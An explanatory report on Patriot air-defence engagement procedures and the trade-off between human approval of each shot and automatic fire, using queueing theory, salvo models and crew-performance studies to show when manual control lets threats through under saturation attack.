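# Manual Control of Air Defences Under Saturation Attack: What Distrust of Automation Costs and What It Protects

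## How an air-defence engagement works and what manual mode changes

Ground-based air defence means finding hostile aircraft and missiles, usually by radar, and shooting them down before they reach a city, a base or an army in the field. In the larger missile systems, computers now do most of this work while a small crew supervises. Crews and commanders can still limit what the computer does on its own by requiring a person to approve each shot, keeping the launchers on standby, or withdrawing a unit's permission to fire. Any such move away from automatic fire is called a manual reversion.

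People usually take that step because they fear a false engagement, which is a shot at a friendly or civilian aircraft, or at an object that is not there. A false engagement that hits one's own side is called friendly fire, or fratricide in military sources. The opposite error is to let a threat through the defence, and such a threat is called a leaker. Guarding against one error tends to make the other more likely, most of all in a saturation attack, when more threats arrive, closer together, than the defence can engage in time. Critics of manual reversion argue that under such an attack it only shifts risk from friendly aircrews to people on the ground. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what a crew does during an engagement, which is the whole sequence from detecting an object to firing at it and checking the result.

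### One engagement on Patriot

Patriot, a US Army surface-to-air missile system, is a good example because its crew manual is public. The nine-step procedure in the Department of the Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) clearly shows how the crew and computer divide the work, although it predates Patriot's ability to engage ballistic missiles and the software has changed several times since.

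A Patriot battery has one radar, up to eight launchers with four missiles each, and a truck-mounted shelter. The shelter is the only part people occupy during the fight, and two operators sit at consoles inside it. One starts and monitors engagements, and the other makes sure the battery does not engage friendly aircraft. Up to six batteries answer to a battalion, which has its own similar shelter.

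An engagement begins with a search, in which Patriot's software steers the radar beam across an assigned sector while the antenna stays still. Operators can narrow the sector, though the Army advises against it because any change can only reduce coverage. When the beam finds an object, the computer opens a track, a running record of the object's position and course. The battalion's computer then matches that track against those of the other batteries so that one aircraft does not appear as several. Operators can drop a track, but the radar will probably find the same object again. If the battalion's track file overflows, the software discards the least threatening tracks until the rest fit, without needing anyone's approval.

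The battery next sorts friend from enemy using identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio exchange in which it sends a coded challenge and a transponder aboard a friendly aircraft returns the right reply. A valid reply is strong evidence of a friend, but a missing reply proves little, because a friendly aircraft may carry a broken or wrongly set transponder. After Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the identification systems aboard coalition aircraft had "performed very poorly", as SpaceNews reported.

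The software therefore uses the IFF reply as one item in a points score. It adds points when a track fits the criteria for a friendly aircraft, such as keeping to a safe-passage corridor, and subtracts them for signs such as jamming or flight through a prohibited zone. Every few seconds it converts the total into a label: friend, assumed friend, unknown or hostile. The crew exerts much of its influence before the battle, when it enters the corridors and zones and chooses one of three fixed sets of point values, for peacetime, heightened alert or war. During the battle, the crew can override labels by hand. A valid reply in Mode 4, the encrypted military form of IFF, automatically makes any track a "true friend", though an operator can revoke that label.

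Permission to fire on a track depends on the weapons control status as well as the track's label. Commanders set this status for the battery's whole area or for blocks of airspace inside it. Under "weapons free" the computer may automatically engage both unknown and hostile tracks, and under "weapons tight" only hostile ones. Under "weapons hold" it engages nothing automatically, although an operator can still engage a hostile track by hand. The Department of the Army recommends hold for maximum protection of friendly aircraft, and free for the greatest effect against hostile and unknown aircraft.

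For each eligible track, the computer works out which defended places are in danger and how long the battery has left to fire, which is the time the target needs to reach the place minus the missile's flight time. With a target 90 seconds out and a 40-second flight (invented figures), 50 seconds remain. The decision window, the time between a usable track and the last moment a shot can still succeed, closes when that number reaches zero. The computer then ranks the targets, first by the importance of the place in danger and then mostly by missile flight time, moving up any target with less than ten seconds left. It re-sorts this queue once a second, but the order on the operator's screen changes only when the operator presses a switch. Until then, a track number blinks to show that the list is out of date.

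Up to this point the two engagement modes are identical. In semi-automatic mode the system tracks and recommends, but fires only when a person authorises the shot. The operator watches a countdown to the moment when a launch would have a good chance of success, presses the engage switch for that target, and goes on to the next. If the battalion directs the fight, an operator there presses a switch, which triggers an alert in the battery's shelter, and a battery operator must acknowledge the alert and press a switch too. In automatic mode the same countdown ends in a launch unless a person vetoes it. Units can set an "operator override time" of 0 to 30 seconds, which keeps each target on display for at least that long before an automatic launch. If it is set to zero, the crew can still veto a launch but has no guaranteed time to do so.

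The computer then picks a launcher, reserves radar time to guide the missile, and sends a last IFF challenge. A valid Mode 4 reply cancels the shot, and a valid reply in one of the simpler modes puts it on hold. If the battery's IFF equipment is out of action, the software skips the check. After the intercept, the computer assesses whether the missile destroyed the target. If it has no positive result after a set delay, it records a failure and reconsiders the target for another shot. The Army tells operators not to intervene in this assessment unless they have definite information.

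In a system like this, software finds, tracks, labels and ranks the targets even in semi-automatic mode, and the operator approves fire on the symbols it displays. The common picture of "manual" fire, with a gunner choosing targets by eye, does not apply. Semi-automatic mode does not correct wrong labels, and the operator will catch one at the approval step only by knowing something the computer does not or by checking the reasons behind the label. Every target in the queue, correctly labelled or not, also takes up service time, which is the time the crew needs to decide on one track.

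Patriot also has a manual identification mode, in which every track starts as unknown and a person must label it. This setting is separate from the firing mode, so a crew can approve each shot by hand while the computer does all the labelling. The Army preferred automatic identification, arguing that it was faster and more consistent and left operators free to handle unusual cases.

### Where the automatic mode came from

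John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, worked on Patriot for the US Army from the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls asking one of the contractor's engineers where the logic of the automatic mode came from. The engineer said it came from Safeguard, the first operational American anti-ballistic-missile system, which the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s and then gave up under an arms treaty. Safeguard was meant to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once a person gave the go-ahead, the computer fought the battle more or less alone. Hawley thinks this design was reasonable because there was little time and the tolerance for risk in a nuclear war was very high.

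Patriot engages targets at lower altitudes, where many tracks are ambiguous and some of those are friendly. Hawley calls the borrowed logic "brittle" in these conditions, meaning that it is unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. He also objects that the automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement once it has begun. He regards semi-automatic mode as ordinary progress from Hawk, Patriot's predecessor.

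Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes closely match adjacent levels on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, which Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) reproduce in *The Human Side of Automation*. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level six, the operator has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. If the crew is too distracted or overloaded to respond, the system therefore fires at nothing in semi-automatic mode and at every eligible target in automatic mode.

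The sources disagree about which mode the Army meant its crews to use. Hawley reports that when Patriot entered service in January 1984, the guidance was not to use the automatic mode. The 1987 manual makes it the preferred mode, "because of the anticipated intensity of future conflicts". Perhaps the guidance changed in between, or perhaps the two statements addressed different threats. By 1987, when Patriot's targets were still aircraft, the Army was already citing the prospect of a heavy raid to justify automatic fire.

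Patriot gained a limited ability to engage ballistic missiles from 1988. Hawley considers these engagements too complex and too short for a person to take part in each one, and Hawley and colleagues note that in both Gulf wars, in 1991 and 2003, crews fought them in a fully automatic mode that operators monitored. Switching to manual control against ballistic missiles would therefore not return crews to an older, proven method, because they used automatic mode against this threat from the first Scud.

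### Three ways of stepping back

Requiring approval of each shot is the mildest reversion to manual control. On the original Patriot, it meant selecting semi-automatic mode. Later versions have Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. The crew keeps the decision but must spend time on every target, so the total time required grows with the number of targets.

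Putting the launchers on standby leaves the computer in automatic mode but with nothing to fire. Some Patriot units began doing this in 2003, after the first of that year's two friendly-fire incidents, because commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Operators should be approving fire at a particular target, but with standby they approve only the readying of a launcher. Once a launcher returns to ready, the system engages any track that already meets its criteria, so an order to ready the launchers as a precaution has the effect of an order to fire. The second incident happened this way. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley judged standby a poor way to prevent automatic launches and presented Weapon Safe as a replacement that has the same effect without this drawback.

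Commanders can withdraw a unit's permission to fire without changing its equipment. American Patriot batteries work under the operational control of the Air Force, which after the second incident barred them from engaging anything, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to request approval, and in Hawley's view the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more missiles came, so nobody learned how much the order would have weakened the defence. By his account, the Air Force still held authority over every Patriot shot as of 2017.

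These measures differ in who can undo them and how fast. An operator can approve a shot with a switch, but a battery without permission to fire must wait for another headquarters to grant it, however good its crew or clear its radar picture.

### Misuse, disuse and the argument over manual control

Parasuraman and Riley defined the standard terms for this dispute in a 1997 paper. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation. They attribute disuse mainly to false alarms, which they say happen because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the real event is.

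An invented example shows why rarity matters so much. Suppose a battery tracks 1,000 friendly aircraft for every hostile missile, recognises every missile, and wrongly labels one friendly aircraft in 500 as hostile. It will then raise two false alarms for each real one, and a crew that hesitates is behaving sensibly. Now let 50 missiles arrive among the same 1,000 aircraft. The battery reports 52 hostile tracks, and 50 of them (96%) are real. The machine is exactly as good as before, but the hesitation that was wise on a quiet day may now let missiles through. (In a real raid debris and jamming would probably raise the error rate, so the improvement would be smaller.)

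The example also shows why not every reversion to manual control should be called disuse. Leaving automation off is disuse only if using it would have given a better result, just as relying on it is misuse only if somebody should have checked it or left it off. Calling a reversion disuse therefore assumes that the computer would have done better in those particular conditions.

Hawley distinguishes operators who are "in the loop", acting on every shot, from those "on the loop", who supervise and can veto. He argues that a large number of incoming ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who stay in the loop or "too closely on-the-loop", by which he means that they distrust the automation and deny it the latitude the engagement demands. He bases this judgement on 35 years' experience, without measurements, and confines it to ballistic missiles. Extending it to drones, cruise missiles or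 a mixed raid takes further argument. So does the claim that the defended population bears the risk, which requires that the crew falls behind, that the targets it misses are real, and that the battery still had the missiles to stop them.

The opposing claim is that a sceptical crew is the last check on faulty software. An operator may know of a returning patrol, or have heard a radio call, that the points score does not include. If the software mislabels a friendly aircraft whose transponder is silent, the final IFF check will not stop the system from firing, and in automatic mode only an operator's veto can. The Defense Science Board drew this lesson from Patriot operations in 2003. According to SpaceNews, it found that most of them were autonomous and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, and it called for "more operator involvement and control".

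Hawley wrote in Armed Forces Journal that operators, not the automated system, must be the ultimate decision makers, and in 2017 his first condition for using automation prudently was that its users accept that it is fallible. He reconciles this with his warning about saturation by making trust depend on the situation, with crews learning from experience when the system is reliable and when it needs a closer look. This is demanding for crews, and Hawley thought the Army's training for them fell short both before 2003 and long afterwards.

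## Time and numbers: when a raid exceeds what a crew can authorise

Hawley based his warning about saturation on experience, but anyone can check much of it with arithmetic. Each threat gives the crew a limited time to act, and each decision uses some of it. The time available depends on the threat's distance and speed, and ranges from a quarter of an hour for a slow drone to less than half a minute for a hypersonic missile. How long each decision takes depends on the people making it and is much harder to estimate.

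### How long the decision window lasts

To find the decision window, divide the distance at which the radar detects the threat by the threat's speed, then subtract the interceptor's flight time. An interception directly above the defended place is of little use, so it makes sense to stop counting at some last acceptable point, say 10 km out:

decision window = (detection distance − 10 km) ÷ threat speed − interceptor's flight time to 10 km

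For low-flying threats, the curve of the Earth limits the detection distance. The standard formula, as given in RF Essentials' *How do I calculate the radar horizon for a surface-based radar*, adds the antenna's distance to the horizon to the target's. It also enlarges the Earth's radius by a third, because the atmosphere bends radar beams slightly downwards. With heights in metres and the answer in kilometres, it reduces to:

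radar horizon ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height)

An antenna 10 m up can therefore detect a cruise missile flying at 15 m from about 29 km away, and a drone flying at 100 m from about 54 km. Putting the antenna on a 30 m mast adds less than 10 km against the cruise missile, or about 35 seconds of warning. These distances are upper limits. According to RF Cafe, a website that reprints a US Navy engineering handbook, most aircraft radars lack the power to detect small objects so far away, and a ground radar can have the same trouble with a small drone. A ballistic missile flies far above the horizon, so the radar's own range limits how far away it can be detected.

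The table applies these formulas to four weapons. The weapons' speeds, Patriot's 100 km radar range and its PAC-3 interceptor's speed of 83 km a minute come from *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020), a student project at the US Naval Postgraduate School that gathered open-source data. The flying heights, the 10 m antenna and the 15 seconds per decision are assumptions.

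| Threat and speed | Detection distance | Decision window | Approvals one operator can fit in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed-129 drone, 2.9 km a minute | 54 km (horizon) | 15 minutes | 60 |
| Kalibr cruise missile, 16 km a minute | 29 km (horizon) | 64 seconds | 4 |
| Khalij Fars short-range ballistic missile, 62 km a minute | 100 km (radar range) | 80 seconds | 5 |
| DF-17 hypersonic missile, 206 km a minute | 100 km (radar range) | 19 seconds | 1 |

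These rough figures are based on a threat that flies straight in at a constant speed and an interceptor that reaches full speed at once. They also count time from first detection, although a usable track takes a little longer. Most of these simplifications make the windows look longer than they would be.

Drones are the only threat in the table that strains a crew through numbers alone. An operator has time to approve a shot at a drone and then reverse the decision. The other three threats leave little time even in small numbers. The low cruise missile leaves less time than the ballistic missile, despite flying at about a quarter of the speed, because the radar detects it so late. The hypersonic missile leaves by far the least, 19 seconds, if the battery has only its own radar. With the 310 km range that Jones and colleagues give for the Navy's Aegis radar, the window grows to about 80 seconds,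 the same as for the short-range ballistic missile.

In *The Role of Airborne Early Warning & Control Platforms*, an article for the Center for International Maritime Security, Suorsa reports concentrated salvos of 200 to 300 one-way attack drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine, and almost 1,500 launched at Ukraine in one 24-hour period in May 2026. At 15 seconds each, 1,500 approvals would take one operator about six hours, so a single console could in principle handle the whole country's drones if they came evenly spaced. Salvos are harder to handle. Approving shots at 250 drones that arrive together would take one operator over an hour, so the defence would need four or five consoles to finish within the 15-minute window.

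But the crew has 15 minutes only if the radar picks up the drone as soon as it clears the horizon. Suorsa explains that this often fails because drones are small, slow and low, and ground radars struggle to separate them from hills, buildings, wind farms and even moving cars. If the battery has no firm track until the drone is 15 km away, the window shrinks to about a minute and a half, and the crew is short of time as well as facing many drones. One operator can approve six shots in that window, hardly more than against ballistic missiles. Guns and short-range missiles can fire later, which gives the crew some more time.

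Putting the radar on an aircraft helps with both problems. An airborne radar looking down can pick out moving objects by the Doppler shift, the change in frequency that relative motion causes, and its horizon is much more distant. By the same formula, an antenna at 9,000 m could detect the low cruise missile from about 400 km, or 25 minutes away. The ground battery may still be unable to guide an interceptor until its own radar has the target. But those 25 minutes give people time to identify the object before the battery's decision window opens, and identification is presumably the slow part of an approval.

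### A queue whose customers leave

When several threats are inside their windows at once, they queue for the crew's attention, and any threat the crew does not decide on in time gets through the defence.

This is an old problem in operations research. Barrer's *Queuing with Impatient Customers and Indifferent Clerks* (1957), from the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group in Washington, considers customers who stay available for a fixed time and then leave, served or not. Barrer calculated how often customers escape and checked the answer against a random simulation. His opening paragraph, which Improbable Research's *How waiting in line is like war* (2012) reproduces, gives as examples a man who wants a haircut in his lunch hour and an aeroplane that anti-aircraft weapons can engage only while it is in range.

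His companion paper, *Queuing with Impatient Customers and Ordered Service* (1957), distinguishes customers who stay to the end once service has begun from those who leave at the deadline even if the clerk is halfway through. A threat awaiting authorisation behaves like the second kind, because an approval that comes two seconds late is useless, however much work the operator has put into it.

Later papers varied the assumptions. In *Some Queuing Problems with Balking and Reneging. I* (1963), customers may refuse to join a long queue, and those who do join lose patience after a random time. *Queueing Theory with Reneging* (Bocquet, 2005) reviewed this literature for Australia's defence science organisation, with the interception of ships, aircraft and missiles as a leading example. The review is useful because it reduces the results to formulas that fit in a spreadsheet.

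The most important quantity is the load:

load = arrival rate × service time ÷ number of consoles

A console's load is the time a decision takes divided by the time between new threats. If a decision takes 15 seconds and a new threat appears every 30, the load is 0.5 and the console is idle half the time. If a threat appears every 10 seconds, the load is 1.5. Below a load of 1, the crew can in principle decide on every threat, though a cluster of arrivals may still cause losses if there is little time to act on each one. Above 1, the largest share of threats the crew can decide on is one divided by the load, or two thirds at a load of 1.5. Training and motivation can raise this share only by shortening the decision.

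A sensible crew authorises two thirds of the threats in time, but a crew that works strictly in order of arrival can do far worse. Suppose a threat appears every 10 seconds, each has a 60-second window, and a single operator takes 15 seconds per decision. The operator falls 5 seconds further behind with every threat and approves the tenth just as its window closes. The eleventh has only 10 seconds left when the operator reaches it, so its window closes before the decision is finished. Every later threat also has 10 seconds left when the operator reaches it, so the operator works constantly but approves nothing after the tenth.

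Bocquet finds the same collapse in the formulas, and it is sharpest when every decision takes about the same time. Bocquet calls this a "dumb server" model because an intelligent server would change its habits under overload. The remedy is to ignore any track that cannot be finished in time. In the example, the eleventh threat is one of these. An operator who skips it has 20 seconds for the twelfth and from then on completes two out of every three, with the same raid and equipment.

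The order in which an operator handles targets also matters. *Maximizing Service Reward for Queues with Deadlines* (Raviv and Leshem, 2018) recounts the classic result that, if there is enough time to serve every customer in a queue, always serving the one with the earliest deadline will meet every deadline. Suppose an operator is working through a dozen slow drones when four cruise missiles come over the horizon. If he finishes the drones first, all four missiles may get through. If he switches at once, he can approve four shots in the 64 seconds available, and the drones will still be minutes away. In a mixed raid, rigid habits therefore do more harm than slowness.

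When a crew doesn't have time to deal with every track, taking the earliest deadline first is no longer a reliable rule. Raviv and Leshem study data packets, whose processing time a router knows on arrival, and show that using this knowledge beats the earliest-deadline rule. An operator doesn't know in advance how long a track will take to assess, but he can often guess that a fast object falling steeply will take less time than an aircraft with a silent transponder.

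Patriot moves up any target with less than ten seconds left. This rule makes sense in automatic mode, because the computer can still fire in time. But for an operator who needs 15 seconds to decide, it puts the targets he cannot finish at the top of the list. The effect could be small, because real operators may need much less than 15 seconds for a simple case and can pick a different target. Still, the problem suggests that a display designed for one mode may serve the other badly.

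### Twenty threats in sixty seconds

These formulas describe a steady stream, but the worst raids arrive all at once. Suppose 20 identical missiles appear together, each with a 60-second window. An operator takes 15 seconds to make a decision and the computer takes 2. One console can handle four of the missiles, and two can handle eight. The computer can handle all 20 in 40 seconds.

The battery now has a limited number of interceptors and fires two at each target. For simplicity, we assume every pair hits. The table shows how many of the 20 targets get through.

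| Who authorises | 16 interceptors | 64 interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| One console | 16 leakers | 16 leakers |
| Two consoles | 12 leakers | 12 leakers |
| Computer | 12 leakers | None |

Whether manual control lets more missiles through depends partly on how many interceptors are in the launchers. With 16, the battery can engage at most eight targets. The two-console crew already reaches that limit, so switching to automatic gains nothing, and the crew is not to blame for the 12 missiles that get through. With 64, the battery can engage 32 targets, and the same crew, working exactly as before, lets through 12 missiles that the battery had the means to stop.

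The one-console row differs because four approvals use only eight interceptors, so automation would save four more targets even with the smaller stock. This row is more realistic for Patriot, since only one of the battery's two operators starts engagements. If both approve shots, the battery handles twice as many threats but no longer has anyone whose only job is to prevent friendly fire.

If people want to check each shot before the battery fires, a queue still forms in automatic mode, because the same two people can examine at most eight tracks in 60 seconds. The mode only determines whether the battery fires at the other 12.

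Suppose that one of the 20 "missiles" is really a friendly aircraft with the wrong label. Assume, generously, that the operator checks tracks in random order and always spots the mistake when he checks that one. In semi-automatic mode the aircraft is safe, but on average about 11 missiles get through. In automatic mode, with plenty of interceptors, no missiles get through, but the battery has a 60% chance of shooting down the aircraft. If 10 of the 20 tracks were friendly, on average automatic mode would hit six friendly aircraft and semi-automatic mode would let six missiles through.

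So when a raid overloads a crew, manual control shifts risk from aircrews to people on the ground, and automatic fire does the reverse. This trade-off depends on how many of the tracks are hostile, which the crew may not know at the time. On these numbers, the case for automatic fire is strong in a heavy raid with few friendly aircraft nearby, but much weaker when many aircraft are returning and their identification is doubtful.

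### Salvo models and the second shot

The naval analyst Wayne Hughes described the same cut-off in a model of missile combat between fleets, published in 1995. In its simplest form, the number of missiles that get through equals the number arriving minus the number the defenders can stop. Dividing this by the number of hits needed to disable a ship gives the number of ships lost. If the defenders can stop eight missiles, none get through when eight or fewer arrive, 12 get through when 20 arrive, and 17 get through when 25 arrive.

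Because of this threshold, experience of small raids is a poor guide to large ones. Against six missiles, the two-console crew in the example does as well as the computer, and after a dozen such raids a commander could conclude that manual control lets no extra missiles through. That would be true of those raids, but in a salvo of nine the crew lets through one more missile than the computer, and the gap grows by one with each additional missile.

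Hughes's version is too simple, since no defence is perfect up to its limit and useless beyond it. In *Hard and Soft Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats* (2025), Atkinson and Kress give each interceptor a probability *p* of hitting, so that a threat survives *N* independent shots with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. They then ask how a defender should divide those shots between successive salvos. (This is Moshe Kress, not the Kress of the student project.) Their model also includes jamming and other "soft" measures, but the interceptor part alone complicates the 20-threat example.

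Suppose *p* is 0.8. If the battery fires two interceptors together, a threat gets through 4% of the time. If it fires one, checks the result and fires a second only after a miss, the threat still gets through 4% of the time, but the battery uses an average of 1.2 interceptors per threat. A stock of 16 would then cover about 13 threats instead of eight. Automation could therefore help even a battery that is short of interceptors, provided the faster decision leaves enough time for the check and a second shot. The model assumes that threats come one at a time and that the defender knows for certain whether an interceptor has hit. Neither assumption is safe in a dense raid.

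### A simulation that divides the clock

Jones and colleagues used a simulation to study how much automation a defence needs as threats get faster. At first, the result looks like strong support for taking people out of the decision.

They divided an engagement into 17 steps, from collecting data to authorising another shot after a miss. Each step had a level of automation on the ten-level scale, where a person does everything at level 1 and the computer acts alone at level 10. They then chose three pairings of threat and radar:

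- a Chinese WZ-8 drone that a long-range early-warning radar detects 58.65 minutes out;
- a Chinese DF-21D missile, with 9.72 minutes;
- a DF-17 that a ship's Aegis radar detects 1.51 minutes out.

They ran each case 1,000 times, letting the times vary by up to 10% either way.

With people doing every step, the defence beat the drone every time. For the DF-21D, the students first matched automation to risk, giving routine steps such as collecting data to the computer and keeping a person in charge of the two they rated most dangerous, checking for nearby friendly forces and choosing how to attack. The defence lost all 1,000 runs because it was still choosing how to attack when the missile arrived. The students then raised the automation of six steps, including the check on friendly forces, and the defence won all 1,000. Against the DF-17, they automated every step and the defence won 835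 runs.

The middle case shows the dilemma at the centre of the dispute, because the step that protects friendly forces was among those that had to go faster. But the simulation only measured whether the defence finished before the missile arrived. It included no friendly aircraft that could be hit by mistake, and it set the chances of detecting and destroying the threat at 100%. It can therefore show how long a careful check takes, but not how valuable the check is.

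The time per step is a bigger weakness. The students had no measurements of how long people take, so they divided the drone's 58.65 minutes by 17 and gave a person 3.45 minutes for each step. Dividing the DF-17's 1.51 minutes in the same way gave the computer about five seconds. They drew a curve for the automation levels in between, which puts level 7, for instance, at 52 seconds. Because the human speed came from the slowest threat and the computer speed from the fastest, it is unsurprising that people beat the drone and that only full automation could compete with the DF-17.

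Dividing the time evenly among the steps is also unrealistic. A fire-control computer should not need five seconds to store data or issue an order it has already prepared, but a person might well need longer than that to judge whether a friendly aircraft is close. If the computer finished its 16 steps in ten seconds in total, a 15-second human approval would fit easily within 1.51 minutes.

However, the students allowed only about six seconds for radars, network and weapons combined, which leaves almost no time for the interceptor's flight. Suppose the interceptor has to meet the DF-17 at 50 km and flies at 72 km a minute, the speed they list for the Navy's SM-2 missile (used here only for its speed). It then needs 42 seconds, and the decision window shrinks from 1.51 minutes to about 34 seconds. In that time, one operator could approve a shot at one such missile, or just possibly two.

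Some entries in the data are also odd. At the listed speed, a missile would cover 2,000 km in 9.72 minutes, yet the students' table gives the DF-21D a range of 12,000 km. Jones and colleagues were open about the limits of their work and recommended collecting real decision times and simulating several threats at once, which their software could not do. Because the project did not simulate a raid, it provides no direct evidence about overload. It does show fairly well that a series of careful steps, each reasonable in itself, can together take longer than a fast missile allows.

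### Where the bottleneck lies

A battery can stop no more threats than its tightest limit permits. In a sudden raid, that is the smallest of these numbers:

- the approvals the crew can complete, which is consoles × window ÷ decision time;
- the targets against which the radar can guide interceptors during the window;
- the ready interceptors divided by the number fired at each target.

The crew is the bottleneck only when the first number is smaller than the other two and smaller than the raid. With a full load of its original 32 missiles, a Patriot battery firing in pairs can engage 16 targets before it has to reload. To keep up with the launchers, a single operator would need to approve a shot every 4 seconds against the low cruise missiles in the first table, and every 5 seconds against the ballistic missiles. Against the hypersonic missile, he would have little more than a second. Few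 people could exercise real judgement at that speed. He would have 56 seconds for each drone, which would be enough time to judge, provided the radar picks them up early.

This is why drone raids and missile raids call for different answers. A battery firing expensive interceptors at a long stream of drones will normally empty its launchers well before its operators run out of time. The crew has time to approve each shot and may have good reason to hesitate, since every interceptor fired at a drone is unavailable later. Against a volley of ballistic missiles, the last chance to fire can pass while the launchers are still nearly full. Newer launchers that carry more, smaller interceptors sharpen this contrast, since a bigger magazine helps only if a person or an automated system can authorise its use in time.

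The radar can also be the limit, because it has to guide each interceptor towards its target and can guide only so many at once. If a radar could support five engagements at a time and each took 20 seconds (invented figures), it could support 15 in a minute. Even the computer in the earlier example would then let five of the 20 missiles through, and faster authorisation would not change that.

A shorter radar warning limits a crew more than a computer. Suorsa reports that during the 2026 war Iran damaged or destroyed many ground-based early-warning radars around the Gulf, and that an attack on a Saudi air base on 27 March destroyed an American E-3 radar surveillance aircraft. If such losses, or rougher terrain, cut the window for a cruise missile from 64 seconds to 32, the single operator can approve two shots instead of four. A computer that takes 2 seconds per track can approve 16 instead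 of 32, still as many as the full launchers hold. Losing warning time therefore strengthens the speed argument for automatic fire, but it also leaves less time to find out that a track is a friendly aircraft.

Commanders can create a bottleneck without changing any equipment by moving the decision to fire to a higher headquarters. Suppose each of a battalion's six batteries faces a new threat every 30 seconds. If each decision takes 15 seconds, each battery's operator has a load of 0.5 and can keep up. If one operator at the battalion must approve every shot instead, that operator has a load of 3. At best, one threat in three then gets a decision in time, even if all six batteries have trained crews and loaded launchers.

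## How crews perform under overload and when they take back control

The overload arithmetic assumes an operator takes 15 seconds for every decision, however busy the raid. Under pressure, some operators decide faster but make more mistakes. Others get stuck on a puzzling track while the rest of the queue runs out of time, and anyone who takes over from the computer mid-raid must first work out what is going on. Both delays make a crew slower than the arithmetic assumes, so it probably undercounts the leakers under manual control.

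### Speed against accuracy

A person judging an ambiguous track gathers evidence over time, so a quicker answer is usually a worse one. Psychologists call this the speed–accuracy trade-off and often draw it as a curve that starts at chance and flattens out as the person approaches the best they can do. A simple curve of this kind is

chance of a correct call = 1 − ½ × e^(−t/5)

where *t* is the number of seconds the operator spends on the track. The 5 is an invented figure that sets how fast useful evidence comes in. An operator who answers at once is guessing and gets half the calls right. After 5 seconds he gets 82% right, and after 15 seconds 98%.

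Suppose this operator has 20 tracks and 60 seconds in semi-automatic mode. The computer has labelled all 20 hostile, but 10 are friendly aircraft. He takes them in random order, has plenty of interceptors, and hits whatever he fires at. On average, the results are:

| Seconds per track | Tracks decided | Leakers | Friendly aircraft hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 | 8.0 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 6 | 7.2 | 0.2 |
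| 5 | 12 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 20 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Hurrying lets fewer threats through, but each further cut in decision time stops fewer extra threats for every additional friendly aircraft hit. Going from 15 seconds to 10 stops five or six more threats per additional aircraft hit, while going from 5 seconds to 3 stops fewer than one and a half. A crew that chose manual control to protect aircrews therefore loses some of that protection when it rushes to keep up. It still keeps much of it, since automatic fire with no human check would hit all 10 aircraft. The trade-off also depends heavily on how quickly operators can identify targets accurately. An operator looking at obvious ballistic missiles would be right almost at once and would lose little by hurrying.

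Crews cannot always choose their pace. When a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, the time for a decision was under 10 seconds, according to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the soldiers who use it.)

### Getting stuck on one track

Attentional tunnelling is the habit of fixing on one piece of information and ignoring the rest. For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) asked 29 Patriot soldiers, including crew members, trainers and evaluators, about it. The soldiers said it typically starts when an operator cannot decide what the data mean, and that a cluttered screen, a hectic shelter or a lack of confidence makes it worse. The operator then neglects other tasks, responds late and loses track of the wider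 battle.

An average decision time hides the effect of hard tracks. If nine tracks in ten take 10 seconds and the tenth takes 60, the average is 15 seconds. But the hard track fills a whole 60-second window, so the operator decides on one threat in that minute instead of the four that the average implies. The hard tracks are also likely to be the ones that manual control exists for, such as an aircraft with a silent transponder flying outside its corridor.

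Drzymala and colleagues had the soldiers rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission, with 8 as the most harmful. An incomplete understanding of how the system works came first, with an average of 6.9. Tunnelling came fourth, at 4.8. Some soldiers thought it very damaging, especially for beginners, while others thought that repeated exercises with many targets and interruptions largely cured it. Asked which single skill would help most, the soldiers gave 31 answers, of which eight were about knowledge of the system, seven about critical or adaptive thinking, and only four about thinking faster.

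So these soldiers mostly saw the difficulty as a lack of understanding, though this also affects speed. An operator who knows why the computer has called a track hostile can quickly decide whether to believe it. The rankings are a small group's opinions about possible harm, and people who tunnel may not notice that they are doing it.

"Double-hatting", in which one operator handles both the system's settings and the firing, came last at 2.8, apparently because soldiers regarded it as an unavoidable part of the job. But they said that even a knowledgeable operator could be overwhelmed if the crew divided its work badly. Having both of a battery's operators approve shots would therefore probably not double its capacity, because somebody still has to handle the radios, reports and faults.

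### Taking over in the middle of a raid

Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air defence centre after the 2003 shootings, described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley took the panic to mean the crew's scramble to get back into the loop. The boredom matters too, because research cited by Hawley and colleagues found that even highly motivated people struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. According to Drzymala and colleagues, Patriot crews on deployment typically work for 12 to 24 hours at a time.

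People who have only been watching an automated system notice trouble later and take longer to act on it. Their teamwork may also suffer, because a crew talks less and gets less practice at coordinating while the computer does the work.

Even a short delay can have a long tail. Suppose a threat appears every 20 seconds and each decision takes 15, a load of 0.75. If he needs 30 seconds to rebuild his picture of the battle, a queue forms, and he has only 5 spare seconds in every 20 to work it off. The general rule is:

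time to clear the queue = delay × load ÷ (1 − load)

In this case, the operator needs another 90 seconds to clear the queue. At a load of 0.9, he would need four and a half minutes. With 60-second windows and evenly spaced threats, he misses none after a 30-second delay but misses the first after a 50-second delay. If a second wave arrives before he has cleared the queue, he will have little slack.

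While an operator is catching up, switching to semi-automatic mode before he studies the screen endangers people on the ground, and studying the screen first endangers any friendly aircraft that the computer has mislabelled.

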